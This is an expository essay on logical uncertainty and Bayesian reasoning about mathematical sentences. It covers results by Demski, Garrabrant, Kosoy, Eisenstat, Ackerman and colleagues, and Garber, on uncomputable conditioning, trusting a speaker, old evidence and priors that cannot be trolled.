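If no setting of the variables makes F true, a beep can only follow tails, so the right credence in heads is 0. If at least one setting does, heads with a beep has probability at least 1/2^(n+1), while tails with a beep has probability 1/2^(n+8). The odds of heads are then at least 128 to 1, so the right credence is at least 128/129, or about 99%. Even a rough estimate would be enough to tell whether any setting makes F true, and deciding that is NP-hard. With more coins, the same result holds for any permitted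 error below 1/2.

The observation makes this hard. Before hearing anything, the agent can estimate the probability of a beep to within a few percentage points by simulating the coins many times. To estimate in the same way the probability of heads given a beep, it needs simulated runs that contain a beep, and these may be so rare that it never sees one.

For some decidable theories, lower bounds on computation time don't depend on any unproved conjecture. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that, for some fixed c greater than 0, every decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentences of length n.

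### What no amount of waiting delivers

Gradual propagation covers everything that has a proof, but a program can run forever without the theory proving that it does. For such a program, the proof-listing updater keeps its credence in "this program never halts" at 1/2. We might want an agent to become more confident as the program runs for a million steps, then a billion. Likewise, we might want its credence in Goldbach's conjecture to rise with each even number found to be the sum of two primes, and to approach certainty if the conjecture is true.

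Gaifman's condition, which makes the credence in a universal statement the limit of the credences in its finite parts, would deliver this for universal statements of every kind. But it demands more than a program can achieve, as Demski argued in *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, a mailing-list thread that Laurent started in 2013. An agent that is right about every particular calculation becomes right about all sentences with one quantifier ("for every" or "there is"), because examples prove the existential ones and the condition determines its credences in the universal ones. The same reasoning then applies to sentences with two quantifiers, and so on, so in the limit the agent would be right about all of arithmetic. No program can approach such an assignment of credences. Marcus Hutter, who had proposed a prior that satisfies the condition, replied that he meant it as a theoretical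 gold standard to aim at.

A more modest demand concerns only Π1 sentences, the simplest universal statements. A Π1 sentence has the form "for every x, F(x)", where a program can check F(x) for each x. "This program never halts" and Goldbach's conjecture are both Π1. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where a program can check R(x, y) for each x and y. The twin prime conjecture is Π2 because it states that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2.

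Will Sawin and Demski showed at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that even the modest demand has a serious drawback. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), a reasoner that becomes certain of true Π1 sentences and satisfies some plausible coherence properties must have arbitrarily low limiting credences in some short true Π2 sentences. A comment under the LessWrong post *Some MIRI workshop stuff* quotes a stronger version in which some true Π2 sentence has credence 0.

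The sharper version has a short proof. Suppose a program produces a sequence of reports, and the credence in each sentence converges to a limit. We need three assumptions about these limits:

- Every true Π1 sentence has limit 1.
- If "F holds of this particular x" has limit 1, so does "there is an x of which F holds".
- The limits of a sentence and its negation add up to at most 1.

The device that lets program d compute its own number also lets us write a sentence G that refers to itself: "For every fraction q above 0 and every N, some report after number N gives this sentence a credence below q." G is a Π2 sentence. Since its credences converge, G is true exactly when they converge to 0.

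Suppose G is false. Then for some q and N, every report after number N gives G a credence of at least q. With those values fixed, that statement is a true Π1 sentence, so the agent's credence in it converges to 1. By the second assumption, the agent's credence that such q and N exist also converges to 1. But that claim is the negation of G, so the agent's credence in G must converge to 0, which contradicts the fact that every report after number N gives G at least q. G is therefore true, and the agent's credence in it converges to 0.

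An agent whose limiting credences are fully coherent cannot become certain of every true Π1 sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues state this incompatibility in *Logical Induction*, and we can prove it with another version of program d. Suppose the program can consult a device that solves the halting problem. It could check whether any later report will differ from the current one by more than 1/8, since this is equivalent to checking whether a search ever stops. By repeating the check for later and later reports, it could find the limit of any credence to within 1/8. It could then estimate the agent's limiting credence in "this program outputs 0" and output 0 exactly when the estimate is low.

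Each answer from the device is either that some program halts, which the theory can prove, or that some program never halts, which is a true Π1 sentence. A coherent agent that is certain of all these answers must also be certain of this program's output, which follows from them. But the program outputs 1 if its estimate is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so the agent's limiting credence in the actual output is at most 5/8.

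Garrabrant and colleagues' method is computable, its credences become coherent in the limit, and no credence converges to 0 or 1 without a proof or refutation. The method therefore cannot become certain of every true universal statement. For some programs that never halt, its credence that they never halt stays below 1 even in the limit.

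## When observations are easy to predict but their consequences are not

In the lamp example, the agent accepted Peano arithmetic from the start and learned from the dial only which of many hard questions mattered. Even if an agent assumes less and concentrates on what it will observe next, which a program can often predict, it can still face the same difficulty in working out what the observations mean or in updating on them.

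### A listener who trusts a speaker

Evidence is filtered when someone chooses which facts to pass on. A car dealer who mentions only a car's good points may never lie, but a buyer who ignores the selection will be too optimistic. The standard Bayesian advice is to update on the dealer's choice to mention a point, so the buyer needs beliefs about how the dealer chooses. Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) that no program can do this in general, even if the speaker is simple enough for the listener to predict every remark.

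Demski's listener hears a sequence of sentences and updates by Bayes' rule. He claims that no such listener can meet all four of these conditions:

- **Rich hypothesis space.** For every set of sentences that a program can list, the listener gives some positive probability to the speaker listing that set.
- **Belief in honesty.** The listener distinguishes X from "the speaker claims X at time t". Given the claim, its credence in X is 1, whenever the claim has positive probability.
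- **Minimal consistency.** The credences in a sentence and its negation add up to at most 1.
- **Computable beliefs.** A program can compute the listener's credences.

Minimal consistency is far weaker than coherence. A listener that gives every sentence credence 1/2 has it, without knowing a single theorem.

A program can meet the first condition. Suppose the listener numbers all programs and assumes that the speaker runs one of them, one step per second. When the program prints a sentence, the speaker claims it, and otherwise stays silent. The listener gives program 0 a probability of 1/2, program 1 a probability of 1/4, and so on. The listener can find out what a program predicts for the first thousand seconds by running it for a thousand steps. The first 20 programs have all but about a millionth of the total probability, so running those 20 gives the probability of any thousand-second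 history to within about one in a million.

### How trust turns predictions into theorems

We fix a program that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic and let H be the hypothesis that the speaker's remarks match its output forever. The proof has four steps:

1. The listener's probability for H starts at some positive number p. As long as the remarks match H, Bayes' rule gives H the new probability p/q, where q is the prior probability of the remarks so far. Rival hypotheses drop out as they make wrong predictions, so q falls towards p and p/q rises towards 1. After finitely many remarks, H has a probability above 50%, say 60%.
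2. Let T be any theorem of Peano arithmetic. According to H, the speaker claims T at a particular time t, perhaps a trillion years from now. The listener's credence that the speaker will claim T at time t is therefore at least 60% already.
3. Since the listener believes the speaker to be honest, its credence in T given that claim is 1. Its credence in T is therefore also at least 60%.
4. If Peano arithmetic refutes a sentence, the sentence's negation is a theorem and has a credence of at least 60%. By minimal consistency, the sentence itself has at most 40%.

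We could now check whether the listener's credence in "program n outputs 0" is above or below 50%. This would separate the programs that output 0 from the programs that output 1. These two sets are computably inseparable, so the listener's beliefs cannot be computable.

Demski labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)", and its statement needs some care. The looser hypothesis that the speaker lists the theorems in some order doesn't predict any particular remark. A listener could spread its probability over so many orders that each one had probability zero, and then step 1 would fail. We can fix this by assuming that one particular listing has positive probability, as it does for the listener that imagines the speaker running a program.

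Read literally, the first condition is also too broad, because some programs list both a sentence and its negation. If the speaker claims both, a listener that believes the speaker is honest must give both credence 1, which breaks minimal consistency whether or not the beliefs are computable. The proof doesn't need such speakers, so we can assume only that the listener gives positive probability to one listing of the theorems of Peano arithmetic.

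With that change, each condition is needed. Without the honesty condition, the listener can predict the speaker well and still give every arithmetical sentence credence 1/2. Without minimal consistency, the listener can believe everything. Without the rich hypothesis space, it can be sure that the speaker will only report simple sums, which it can check itself. Without computability, it can know every truth of arithmetic and consider only speakers who tell the truth.

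As with the dial, the obstacle is in the prior, not in conditioning. But Demski's listener comes to accept all the consequences of Peano arithmetic by trusting someone who seems to be listing them, without ever having to accept the axioms as a background theory.

### Is honesty to blame?

One commenter on Demski's post asked why the listener couldn't be wrong about what the theorems are, for example by giving 1% to the speaker eventually claiming T and 99% to the speaker claiming the negation. Demski replied that H determines when the speaker claims T, so a listener with more than 50% confidence in H cannot give only 1% to the speaker claiming T.

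The commenter then suggested that honesty was a distraction. In the commenter's view, the problem comes from assuming that an agent can reason now about everything an endless process will output, and the only lesson is that nobody can have a perfect model of the speaker. Demski disagreed, since each of his conditions separately allows the listener's hypotheses to include a perfect model of the speaker. He added that the Bayesian notion of belief does not allow for consequences that a hypothesis implies but the agent cannot yet reach, because a hypothesis already implies all of its consequences.

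Vanessa Kosoy did blame honesty. She pointed out that the condition has no time limit, since it says that anything the speaker will ever claim is true. Honesty requires the credence in T to be at least as high as the credence that the speaker will claim T at time t, for every t. A program can compute the second credence for any one t, but it cannot check all of them. A listener that only predicts remarks doesn't need a credence that the speaker will ever claim T, but one that trusts the speaker needs a credence in T today. I think this also explains the commenter's suspicion, because a question about whether something will ever happen is uncomputable even when the listener trusts nobody.

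Kosoy restated the problem in terms of rewards. An agent, Alice, interacts repeatedly with Bob and Carol. Bob asks yes-or-no questions and rewards Alice with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Carol tells Alice questions together with their answers. Fully believing in Carol's honesty would mean believing that any answer she ever gives to one of Bob's questions is correct, even if she gives it long after Bob asks. This hypothesis may be too hard to compute for Alice to consider, in which case she cannot learn it. A weaker hypothesis covers only the answers Carol gives no later than 1,000 steps after Bob's question.

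Even the weaker version can't be expressed as an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, because that would require probabilities for everything Alice might observe, including Bob's behaviour, and Bob is too hard to simulate. Kosoy therefore uses incomplete hypotheses, which constrain some of what happens and leave the rest unspecified. If Alice learns the weaker honesty hypothesis combined with a full simulation of Carol, she correctly answers at least those of Bob's questions that Carol has already covered or will cover within 1,000 steps.

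Demski liked the example because the hypothesis "Carol's answers are correct" seems very simple, yet a Bayesian with limited computing power cannot represent it. He compared it to the problem of representing a reasoner who uses a calculator or notepad outside their own mind. But he found the solution unsatisfying. From the outside, Alice is approximating the hypothesis that Carol is perfectly honest as well as she can, but she cannot even suspect that it is true. He would prefer an agent that could consider perfect honesty explicitly and use approximations to reason about it.

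Kosoy answered with a more symmetrical version, in which Bob and Carol each ask a question, let Alice answer, and then reveal the right answer. Perfect honesty is now a manageable incomplete hypothesis, and an agent that learns it answers every question it has heard before correctly, whoever asked. A second incomplete hypothesis simulates Carol, and an agent that learns it answers all of Carol's questions correctly. Alice can learn both, but their conjunction is still too hard to compute, so she may fail to give Bob an answer that follows from the two together, much as the agent with X and "X implies Y" failed to report Y.

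Whether Alice then believes both hypotheses depends on how we define belief. Kosoy saw value in a behaviourist definition, in which believing something means acting optimally given that it is true. Under this definition, Alice can believe each hypothesis separately without being able to believe both at once. Demski conceded that his post was aimed more at orthodox Bayesians than at readers who already knew MIRI's work on logical uncertainty. He thought that, as research, it would be better framed as a negative result about extending the untrollable prior, a method of conditioning on proved facts, to richer kinds of learning.

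Full trust is also unrealistic, since no observation is perfectly reliable, but relaxing the condition a little doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the listener's credence in any sentence, given that the speaker claims it, is at least 90%. With 60% confidence in H, its credence in each theorem is still at least 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. Any fixed level of trust above 50% leads to the same result, because confidence in H can rise as close to 100% as we like. The listener avoids this result only if its trust falls to 50% or below for some claims, such as very long ones it hasn't checked.

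Demski's post lacked a practical case in which Bayes' rule fails, and *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* (2023) offers one. Two camps of news sources each try to persuade us, and we don't know how reliable any source is. If either camp persuades us, we find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's sources unbelievable. A commenter asked for a mathematical definition of this network of sources and a proof of the impossibility. With finitely many sources and levels of reliability, an agent could in principle go through every combination, so any obstacle would be the amount of computation required.

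### An exact reading that encodes the halting problem

Demski's argument depends on sentences and their meanings. Ackerman and colleagues instead study pairs of random quantities, one of which the agent observes. In their examples, a program can compute the joint distribution of the two quantities, so an uncomputable prior is no longer the obstacle.

When an agent observes an exact number, the right credence can be impossible to compute. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she picks a fraction between 0 and 1 from a numbered list, taking the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and so on. If it lands tails, she picks a number between 0 and 1 uniformly at random. The agent sees the exact number. The right credence in heads is 1 if the number is a fraction and 0 if it isn't. But a program must answer after reading finitely many digits, and those digits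 fit both possibilities, so no program can always find the right credence.

Such a program can still do well on average. It can answer "heads" if the point is extremely close to one of the first few fractions on the list, and "tails" otherwise. By including more fractions and narrowing the margin, we can make its average error as small as we like. The main construction by Ackerman and colleagues rules out even this kind of success. It produces a number X between 0 and 1 as follows:

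1. Choose a machine number N at random, with probability 4/5 for machine 0, 4/25 for machine 1, 4/125 for machine 2 and so on.
2. Run machine N and produce the binary digits of X one at a time, tossing a fair coin for each digit while the machine is still running.
3. If the machine halts, produce the next digit with a biased coin that gives 0 with probability 2/3. Use the fair coin for all later digits.

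A program can produce any number of digits of X in this way, because it only has to check whether the machine has halted yet. The joint distribution of N and X is therefore computable. The agent observes X exactly and tries to infer which machine produced it.

If machine n never halts, it makes all values of X equally likely. If it halts, one digit of X is biased. Compared with a machine that never halts, it makes the observed X 4/3 times as likely if that digit is 0, and 2/3 times as likely if it is 1. Let f(n) be this factor, with f(n) = 1 if machine n never halts. By Bayes' rule, the credence in "N = n" is proportional to f(n)/5^n.

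Suppose a program could compute these credences from the digits of X. We give it the digits of 1/3, which is 0.010101... in binary, and choose a machine m that we know runs forever. If we divide the credence in "N = n" by the credence in "N = m" and multiply by 5^(n−m), we get f(n). A rough approximation is enough to distinguish 1 from 4/3 and 2/3, so we could tell whether any given machine halts.

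Ackerman and colleagues also prove that no program can compute the credences on any set of readings with a total probability above 5/6. Even the credence in a single value of N is uncomputable. Calculating it with Bayes' rule requires dividing by the sum of f(m)/5^m over all machines m. Three times this sum has only the base-5 digits 2, 3 and 4, and a 3 in the place for machine m means that machine m never halts. Anyone who could compute the credence in "N = 0" to any accuracy could therefore determine whether each machine halts. The credences are still uncomputable in a smoothed version of the construction, where they vary smoothly with the reading, so sudden jumps are not the cause.

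They also use Kleene's recursion theorem, which let program d compute its own number, to show how little a general method could achieve. The result covers any program that takes a description of a joint distribution and an exact reading, and outputs facts about the updated credences. The program may output nothing, but it must never output a falsehood, and it must handle at least all distributions on finitely many points. For any computable distribution and reading, there is a description of that distribution for which the program outputs no informative fact.

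The description is a program that outputs closer and closer approximations to the distribution while running the fact-finding program on the description's own text. If the fact-finding program ever output an informative fact, the description would switch to a nearby distribution that made the fact false, by placing a little extra probability on the exact reading. The fact-finding program would then have output a falsehood, which it never does, so it never outputs such a fact.

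### Rounding, noise and the return of delay

Conditioning becomes computable again if the agent sees a rounded reading, such as the first 20 binary digits of X. There are finitely many possible readings, each with positive probability, and the agent can find the effect of any machine on those digits by running it for about 20 steps. An agent that has the exact reading can apply the same method to more and more digits, reporting its credences each time. These credences converge to the right ones, but no program can compute how many digits are enough for a given accuracy, since that would make the exact credences computable. The agent therefore propagates the consequences of its observation gradually, even though this setting has no proofs or theorems.

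Bayes' rule also works for continuous readings if a program can compute a bounded, positive density for the reading under each hypothesis. In the halting construction, that density is f(n), which no program can compute. Even where no density exists, updating can be computable if the order of the observations doesn't affect their probability, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. A method by Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy turns a program that generates such observations into one that computes updated beliefs about the hidden quantity behind them.

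Independent measurement noise helps because it supplies a suitable density. If the error follows a bell curve, for example, the agent knows how likely each reading is for each true value of X. In the halting construction, a machine that halts after a thousand steps affects only a digit about a thousand places after the binary point, and even a tiny error hides that digit. The agent can therefore ignore very long runs. As the error shrinks to zero, the credences approach those for the exact reading, but no program can compute how small the error must be to bring them within a given distance of those limits.

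Because real instruments are noisy, the uncomputable case of Ackerman and colleagues is easier to avoid than Demski's. Noise in a measurement hides the distant digits, which carry the information that is hard to compute. In Demski's case, a speaker who is right 90% of the time still conveys whole sentences, however hard they are to prove, and the listener's credence in every theorem still has to exceed 50%.

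## Updating by conditioning on one proved fact at a time

The updater that lists proofs sets a theorem's credence to 1 and leaves every sentence without a proof at 1/2. An agent could learn more from each proof by treating it as evidence. It would start with a prior that obeys only simple logic and use Bayes' rule to condition on each sentence it proves, which also changes its credences in related sentences.

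The simple logic is propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The agent treats a sentence such as Goldbach's conjecture as a single unit that is either true or false. A program can check any propositional relation by going through the combinations of truth values, so it can compute a prior that respects propositional logic, even though it cannot compute one that gives every theorem credence 1. In the opening case, suppose the agent has not yet proved that X implies Y and gives each of the four combinations of X and Y a credence of 1/4. After it observes X, its credence in Y is still 1/2. When it proves "X implies Y" and conditions on it, the combination of X with not-Y is ruled out, and its credence in Y rises to 1.

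### From Hacking to Garber

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard of coherence in 1967. The usual standard forbids any set of bets that would lose money in every logically possible situation. Hacking replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. If someone knows A and knows that A implies B but hasn't put the two together, a situation in which B is false still counts as possible for her. She may therefore doubt a theorem until she learns that it is one. Hacking also pointed out that the standard betting arguments concern credences held at a single time, so they don't show that anyone should change credences by conditioning.

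Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), applied conditioning to logical discoveries to solve the problem of old evidence. The philosopher Clark Glymour had pointed out in 1980 that, under Bayes' rule, a fact that is already known seems unable to support a theory. For example, astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity accounts for the discrepancy, and physicists count this among the best early evidence for his theory. Let T be the theory and E the fact about Mercury. Einstein was already certain of E, so P(E) = 1, and P(T given E) = P(T and E)/P(E) = P(T). Conditioning on E therefore does not change the probability of T.

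Garber argues that Einstein learned that T entails E, rather than E itself. A logically omniscient physicist would have known this as soon as he wrote down the theory, and his initial credence in T would already have reflected it. An ordinary physicist who designs a theory to fit E also knows about the entailment from the start, and Garber accepts that E shouldn't raise that physicist's confidence any further. He also thinks it absurd to treat ignorance of logic as irrational when ignorance of other facts isn't. On his view, not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no worse than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

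Garber considers having the agent set P(E given T) to 1 when it learns that T entails E, then adjust its other credences until they are coherent again. He objects that this gives the agent too little guidance, because some ways of restoring coherence raise its credence in T and others lower it. Conditioning on the entailment determines the new credence in T. To let the agent do this, Garber adds a new basic sentence, "T entails E", for each pair of sentences in its original language. The agent treats it as a unit, like any other basic sentence, except that if T and "T entails E" are both true, E must be true too. Garber proved that the agent can follow this rule, obey the probability laws and still be uncertain about which entailments hold.

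Suppose a physicist is certain of E and gives T a credence of 20%. If T is true, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it entails E, since a true theory that gives any figure for Mercury must give the observed one. If T is false, it would entail E only by luck, and he puts the chance of that at 10%. When he learns that T entails E, his credence in T rises to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08), or 60%. But Garber's rules don't require these numbers. If the physicist had swapped the 60% and the 10%, the same discovery would have lowered his credence in T to 4%. Garber showed that learning an entailment can confirm a theory, but not that it should.

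In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, published alongside Garber's essay, Jeffrey extended this treatment and preferred to speak of the new explanation of common knowledge. Ellery Eells accepted the idea but argued that it answers only part of Glymour's question. The treatment can explain why Einstein's confidence rose in 1915. But a physicist today is already certain of both the perihelion advance and the entailment, so conditioning on either changes nothing, yet the advance is still evidence for the theory. Garber had set this version of the problem aside, assuming that we could handle it by asking how much E would have raised our confidence if we hadn't known it.

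Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), argues that no approach like Garber's can solve the problem and that ordinary Bayesian theory already does. Later versions by Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson and by Jan Sprenger allow a theory to explain the evidence without strictly entailing it, but *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* contends that these versions are either unsound or poorly motivated. These objections mostly concern what makes something evidence, and they leave open whether an agent could absorb logical facts by conditioning. Garber's proposal is incomplete for that purpose because it covers individual discoveries but not an endless stream of them.

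### Two ways to learn the same sentence

In *The Two-Update Problem Part 1*, Demski describes a related difficulty with priors over mathematical sentences. He reports that he and Garrabrant kept finding two ways for an agent to learn a sentence X. The agent can condition on X, or it can add X to its axioms and rebuild its prior from scratch. The two methods gave different credences for every prior they tried.

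A small version of Demski's prior shows the difference. We draw sentences at random from A, not-A, B and not-B, each equally likely, and keep every sentence that doesn't contradict those already kept. The credence in a sentence is the probability that it is true once we have settled both A and B. Without any axioms, each of the four combinations has credence 1/4. Conditioning on "A or B" removes the combination in which both are false, so the credence in A rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the credence in "A and B" rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

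If "A or B" is an axiom before the first draw, that draw is not-A or not-B half the time, and the axiom then forces the other letter to be true. "A and B" can be true only if the first draw is A or B, and then only half the time, so its credence is 1/4. The credence in A is 5/8. The agent has learned the same sentence in both cases but ends up with different beliefs.

The gap can be much larger. *The Two-Update Problem Monotonicity* examines a prior whose credences are chosen to get the best worst-case accuracy score, when the score depends mostly on A and B. With "A or B" as an axiom, this prior still gives A and B about 1/2 each. Since B must be true if A is false, "B and not A" has the same credence as "not A", which is about 1/2. By the same reasoning, "A and not B" also gets about 1/2. That leaves almost nothing for "A and B", even though the added axiom is a consequence of it. This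 cannot happen with Demski's prior, because adding consequences of a sentence to the axioms cannot lower the credence in that sentence.

We could remove the discrepancy by defining the credences under an axiom as the ones that conditioning gives. Demski thinks this misses the point. A program can only approximate these priors, and it does so by searching for proofs and adjusting the credences as it finds them. That adjustment was not conditioning for any of the priors he and Garrabrant studied.

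Demski illustrates why this might matter with a puzzle from Paul Christiano. Two agents want to know whether every number has some property F. Every number does, but this can't be proved. Both agents can use a machine that checks F for one number at a time and gets slower as the numbers grow. The agent with more computing power has already proved F for many small numbers, so it learns nothing when the machine confirms them and has to wait for the large ones. The weaker agent can condition on each small case and quickly become confident that every number has F. The stronger agent seems to be worse off for having thought more, unless its own proofs raise its credence in the general claim as much as the machine's reports would have. Demski warns that this is harder to arrange than it sounds.

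An agent that conditions on every proof avoids the puzzle, because a proof and a report from the machine then have the same effect. Demski pursued this idea for some time before finding that it creates a worse problem.

### Steering an agent with true theorems

Suppose the agent's credence in A is 1/2, and its credence in B given A is also 1/2. It then learns that A implies B. This rules out "A and not B", which had a credence of 1/4. "A and B" still has 1/4 and not-A has 1/2, so the credence in A is now (1/4)/(3/4), or 1/3. Suppose also that the agent's credence in C given not-A is 1/2, and it next learns that not-A implies C. This removes half of the 2/3 that not-A had, leaving A and not-A with 1/3 each, so the credence in A returns to 1/2.

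Such changes are often reasonable. The axiom of choice, a standard principle of set theory, implies that a solid ball can in principle be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). A mathematician who finds this implausible may well lose some confidence in the axiom after learning that it has this consequence.

But an implication also holds whenever its conclusion is a theorem. If Peano arithmetic proves B, it proves "A implies B" for every sentence A, so the implication is no evidence against A. An agent that doesn't yet know B can't tell that the implication holds for this reason, so it lowers its credence in A anyway. Conditioning on "A implies B" lowered its odds on A from 1:1 to 1:2. Ten such implications in a row, each with a new conclusion that the agent thinks 50% likely given A, bring the odds to 1:1,024 and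 the credence below 0.1%. Ten similar implications from not-A bring the credence back to 1/2, and ten more take it above 99.9%, even though all thirty implications are true.

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski calls someone who chooses theorems in this way a troll. If B was independent of A in the agent's prior, announcing B would undo the effect of "A implies B", since B entails the implication. The troll therefore has to withhold B and can move on to new conclusions. A reader of Demski's post suggested that the credence would change little if an implication from not-A always followed an implication from A. In the example, it would then stay between 1/3 and 1/2, but nothing guarantees that proofs will arrive in that order.

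### Why the troll never runs out

The troll needs a new theorem B in which the agent's credence, given A, is at most 1/2. We can build one with a version of program d. The program computes the agent's credence in "this program outputs 0" given A, then outputs 1 if that credence is greater than 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If it outputs 0, B is the sentence "this program outputs 0". If it outputs 1, B is the negation of that sentence. Either way, the agent's credence in B given A was at most 1/2, and Peano arithmetic proves B because the program's run is finite. Learning "A implies B" therefore at least halves the odds of A.

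The agent's new credences are still computable and still obey propositional logic, so the same construction produces another theorem for the next round. If the agent can only approximate its credences, the bound of 1/2 becomes 5/8, as it did for the lamp, and the troll needs a few more theorems.

Demski gives a proof, due mainly to Garrabrant, that relies directly on the fact that no program can separate the theorems of Peano arithmetic from the sentences it refutes. The result has four conditions:

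- A program can compute the agent's credences.
- The credences obey the probability laws for propositional logic.
- No theorem of Peano arithmetic has credence 0, so the agent can condition on any of them.
- The credence in A is strictly between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, some sequence of theorems will push the credence in A as close to 0 as the troll likes, and another will push it as close to 1 as the troll likes. If Peano arithmetic proves or refutes A, the agent's credence becomes correct when the proof or refutation arrives, but it can be almost completely wrong until then.

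Demski had hoped to avoid this by having the agent condition on "B is provable" instead of on B. His agent trusts that whatever is provable is true, and it reasons about provability with a logic simple enough for a program to decide. The troll has to choose its target more carefully, but it can still insert extra theorems into any sequence of theorems so that the agent's credence in some undecidable sentence swings forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

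### Predicting the troll doesn't help

*You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* shows that an agent can't keep its beliefs stable against a very simple troll by foreseeing the implications and giving them high credence in advance. The troll lists all the theorems of Peano arithmetic, B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, and announces "A implies B₁", "A implies B₂" and so on, without looking for theorems that the agent doubts.

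Each announcement multiplies the odds of A by the agent's credence in the new theorem, given A and everything announced so far. The product of all these factors is the agent's prior credence, given A, that every theorem on the list is true. If this product were greater than 0, we could toss coins to choose truth values for all sentences, one by one, with the probabilities that the agent assigns given A, and have a positive chance of producing a completion of Peano arithmetic. No program that tosses coins has a positive chance of doing that, so the product is 0 and the agent's credence in A falls towards 0, even if the agent is unlikely to doubt any one theorem.

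An agent with far more computing power than the troll can still lose. It is safe only if it already knows the theorems when the troll announces them. But Demski worries mainly about an agent that runs its own theorem prover with no troll involved. The troll represents a bad order of proofs, and an agent that searches for proofs in such an order will mislead itself.

### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

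When Demski presented his result at MIRI, someone objected that the agent ignores where its information comes from. If a person shows us balls from a pit, what we should conclude about the colours in the pit depends on whether the person picks balls at random or looks for red ones. Similarly, an agent could condition on a certain theorem being the next one announced, and not only on the theorem itself.

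Sam Eisenstat found a prior that does this, and Demski presents it in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It has three steps:

1. Give every sentence a positive weight, with all the weights adding up to 1.
2. Draw sentences at random according to these weights, skipping any that contradict the earlier ones in propositional logic, and continue forever.
3. Treat the resulting list as the order in which nature announces facts. The credence in a sentence is the probability that it appears somewhere on the list.

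If the agent has heard five announcements and the next one is S, it conditions on "the sixth sentence on the list is S". Demski's older prior used the same kind of random list. Eisenstat added the interpretation of the list's order as the order of the announcements.

Suppose A and not-A have weights of 1/10 each, B and not-B have weights of 1/100 each, and no other sentence bears on them. The agent hears "A implies B". It expects nature to keep drawing from the same weights, so it considers which of the four sentences will come next. A and not-A each have a probability of 0.1/0.22, and B and not-B each have a probability of 0.01/0.22. Drawing A would prove A, drawing not-A or not-B would refute it, and drawing B would leave the credence in A at 1/2. The credence in A is therefore 0.105/0.22, or about 48%. Conditioning on the implication alone would have lowered it to 33%.

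Further implications cannot move the agent's credence in A much more. As long as A is undecided, A and not-A each have a probability of at least 1/10 of being announced next, so the agent's credence in A stays between 10% and 90%, whatever implications the troll announces.

The credences also converge. To see why, take a sentence S and a large finite set of sentences that includes S and has almost all of the weight. The random list will almost certainly settle S before it includes any sentence from outside the set. A set of 20 sentences has about a million combinations of truth values, and the announcements can rule out each combination only once, so they eventually stop ruling any out. Later announcements can only concern sentences outside the set, so they hardly affect the credence in S. The limit depends on which sentences are eventually announced but not on their order. If these include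 every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limiting credences are fully coherent and equal 1 for every theorem.

An agent can approximate Eisenstat's prior as closely as it likes within a time it knows in advance, because the sentence S or its negation will almost certainly appear on the random list within a calculable number of draws.

### The price of being untrollable

The protection is uneven because the weights add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 1% or more. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn presentation of the result, noted that for all but finitely many sentences the guaranteed range is almost the whole interval from 0 to 1. The prior limits how far a troll can move the credences in a few heavily weighted sentences, but it gives no useful bound for most of mathematics.

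The agent also never learns how nature, or the troll, chooses its announcements. After a thousand one-sided implications, it still expects the next announcement to follow the original weights. In his later post on filtered evidence, Demski writes that "Sam's prior is dumb" for this reason. An agent that uses it doesn't look for hidden rules, and assumes that nature will eventually announce any general law that holds. If the agent hears that the first thousand numbers have some property, and the weights favour neither answer for the next number, its credence that the next number has the property stays close to 1/2. A mathematician would by then suspect a pattern. Demski suspects that the prior is computable because it responds so little to such patterns. He offers his theorem about listeners who trust a speaker as a first attempt to answer whether a richer prior could avoid the defect. The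 theorem doesn't deal with trolls directly, but it shows that some forms of richness are impossible.

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes an attempt to let the agent learn rules. The agent collects small programs that accept or reject lists of sentences within a known time, and it discards those that reject what nature has already announced. The surviving programs influence which sentences it expects next. Propositional logic becomes one possible rule among many. A further advantage of this approach is that it lets the agent be unsure about long propositional formulas that would take too much time to check.

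Some sound rules can lead to a dead end. For example, a rule might forbid a list from containing several sentences, the statement that they jointly imply another sentence, and the negation of that other sentence. A list can obey this rule for a long time and then reach a point where adding either a particular sentence or its negation would break the rule. The agent discards any rule that leads to such a dead end, so it comes to expect that a rule which has held so far will one day stop holding. The post leaves this problem unsolved.

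### What conditioning leaves out

Demski had insisted on conditioning because he wanted an agent to approve in advance of how it would later change its mind. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he concludes that he had conflated two kinds of approval. An agent can expect its future credences to match its present conditional credences, which amounts to conditioning. Or it can defer to its future self. For example, its credence in S today, conditional on its credence in S being 70% tomorrow, is 70%.

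Deferring to later beliefs is equivalent to expecting to reach them by conditioning if the agent knows today exactly how it will respond to each proof. An agent that will do more thinking tomorrow usually doesn't know this. For example, someone about to spend an evening checking a long calculation can trust the result without being able to say now what credence each possible discovery will lead to. The agent can therefore plan sensibly around its later beliefs even if it won't reach them by conditioning, and Demski came to think that his argument needed only deference.

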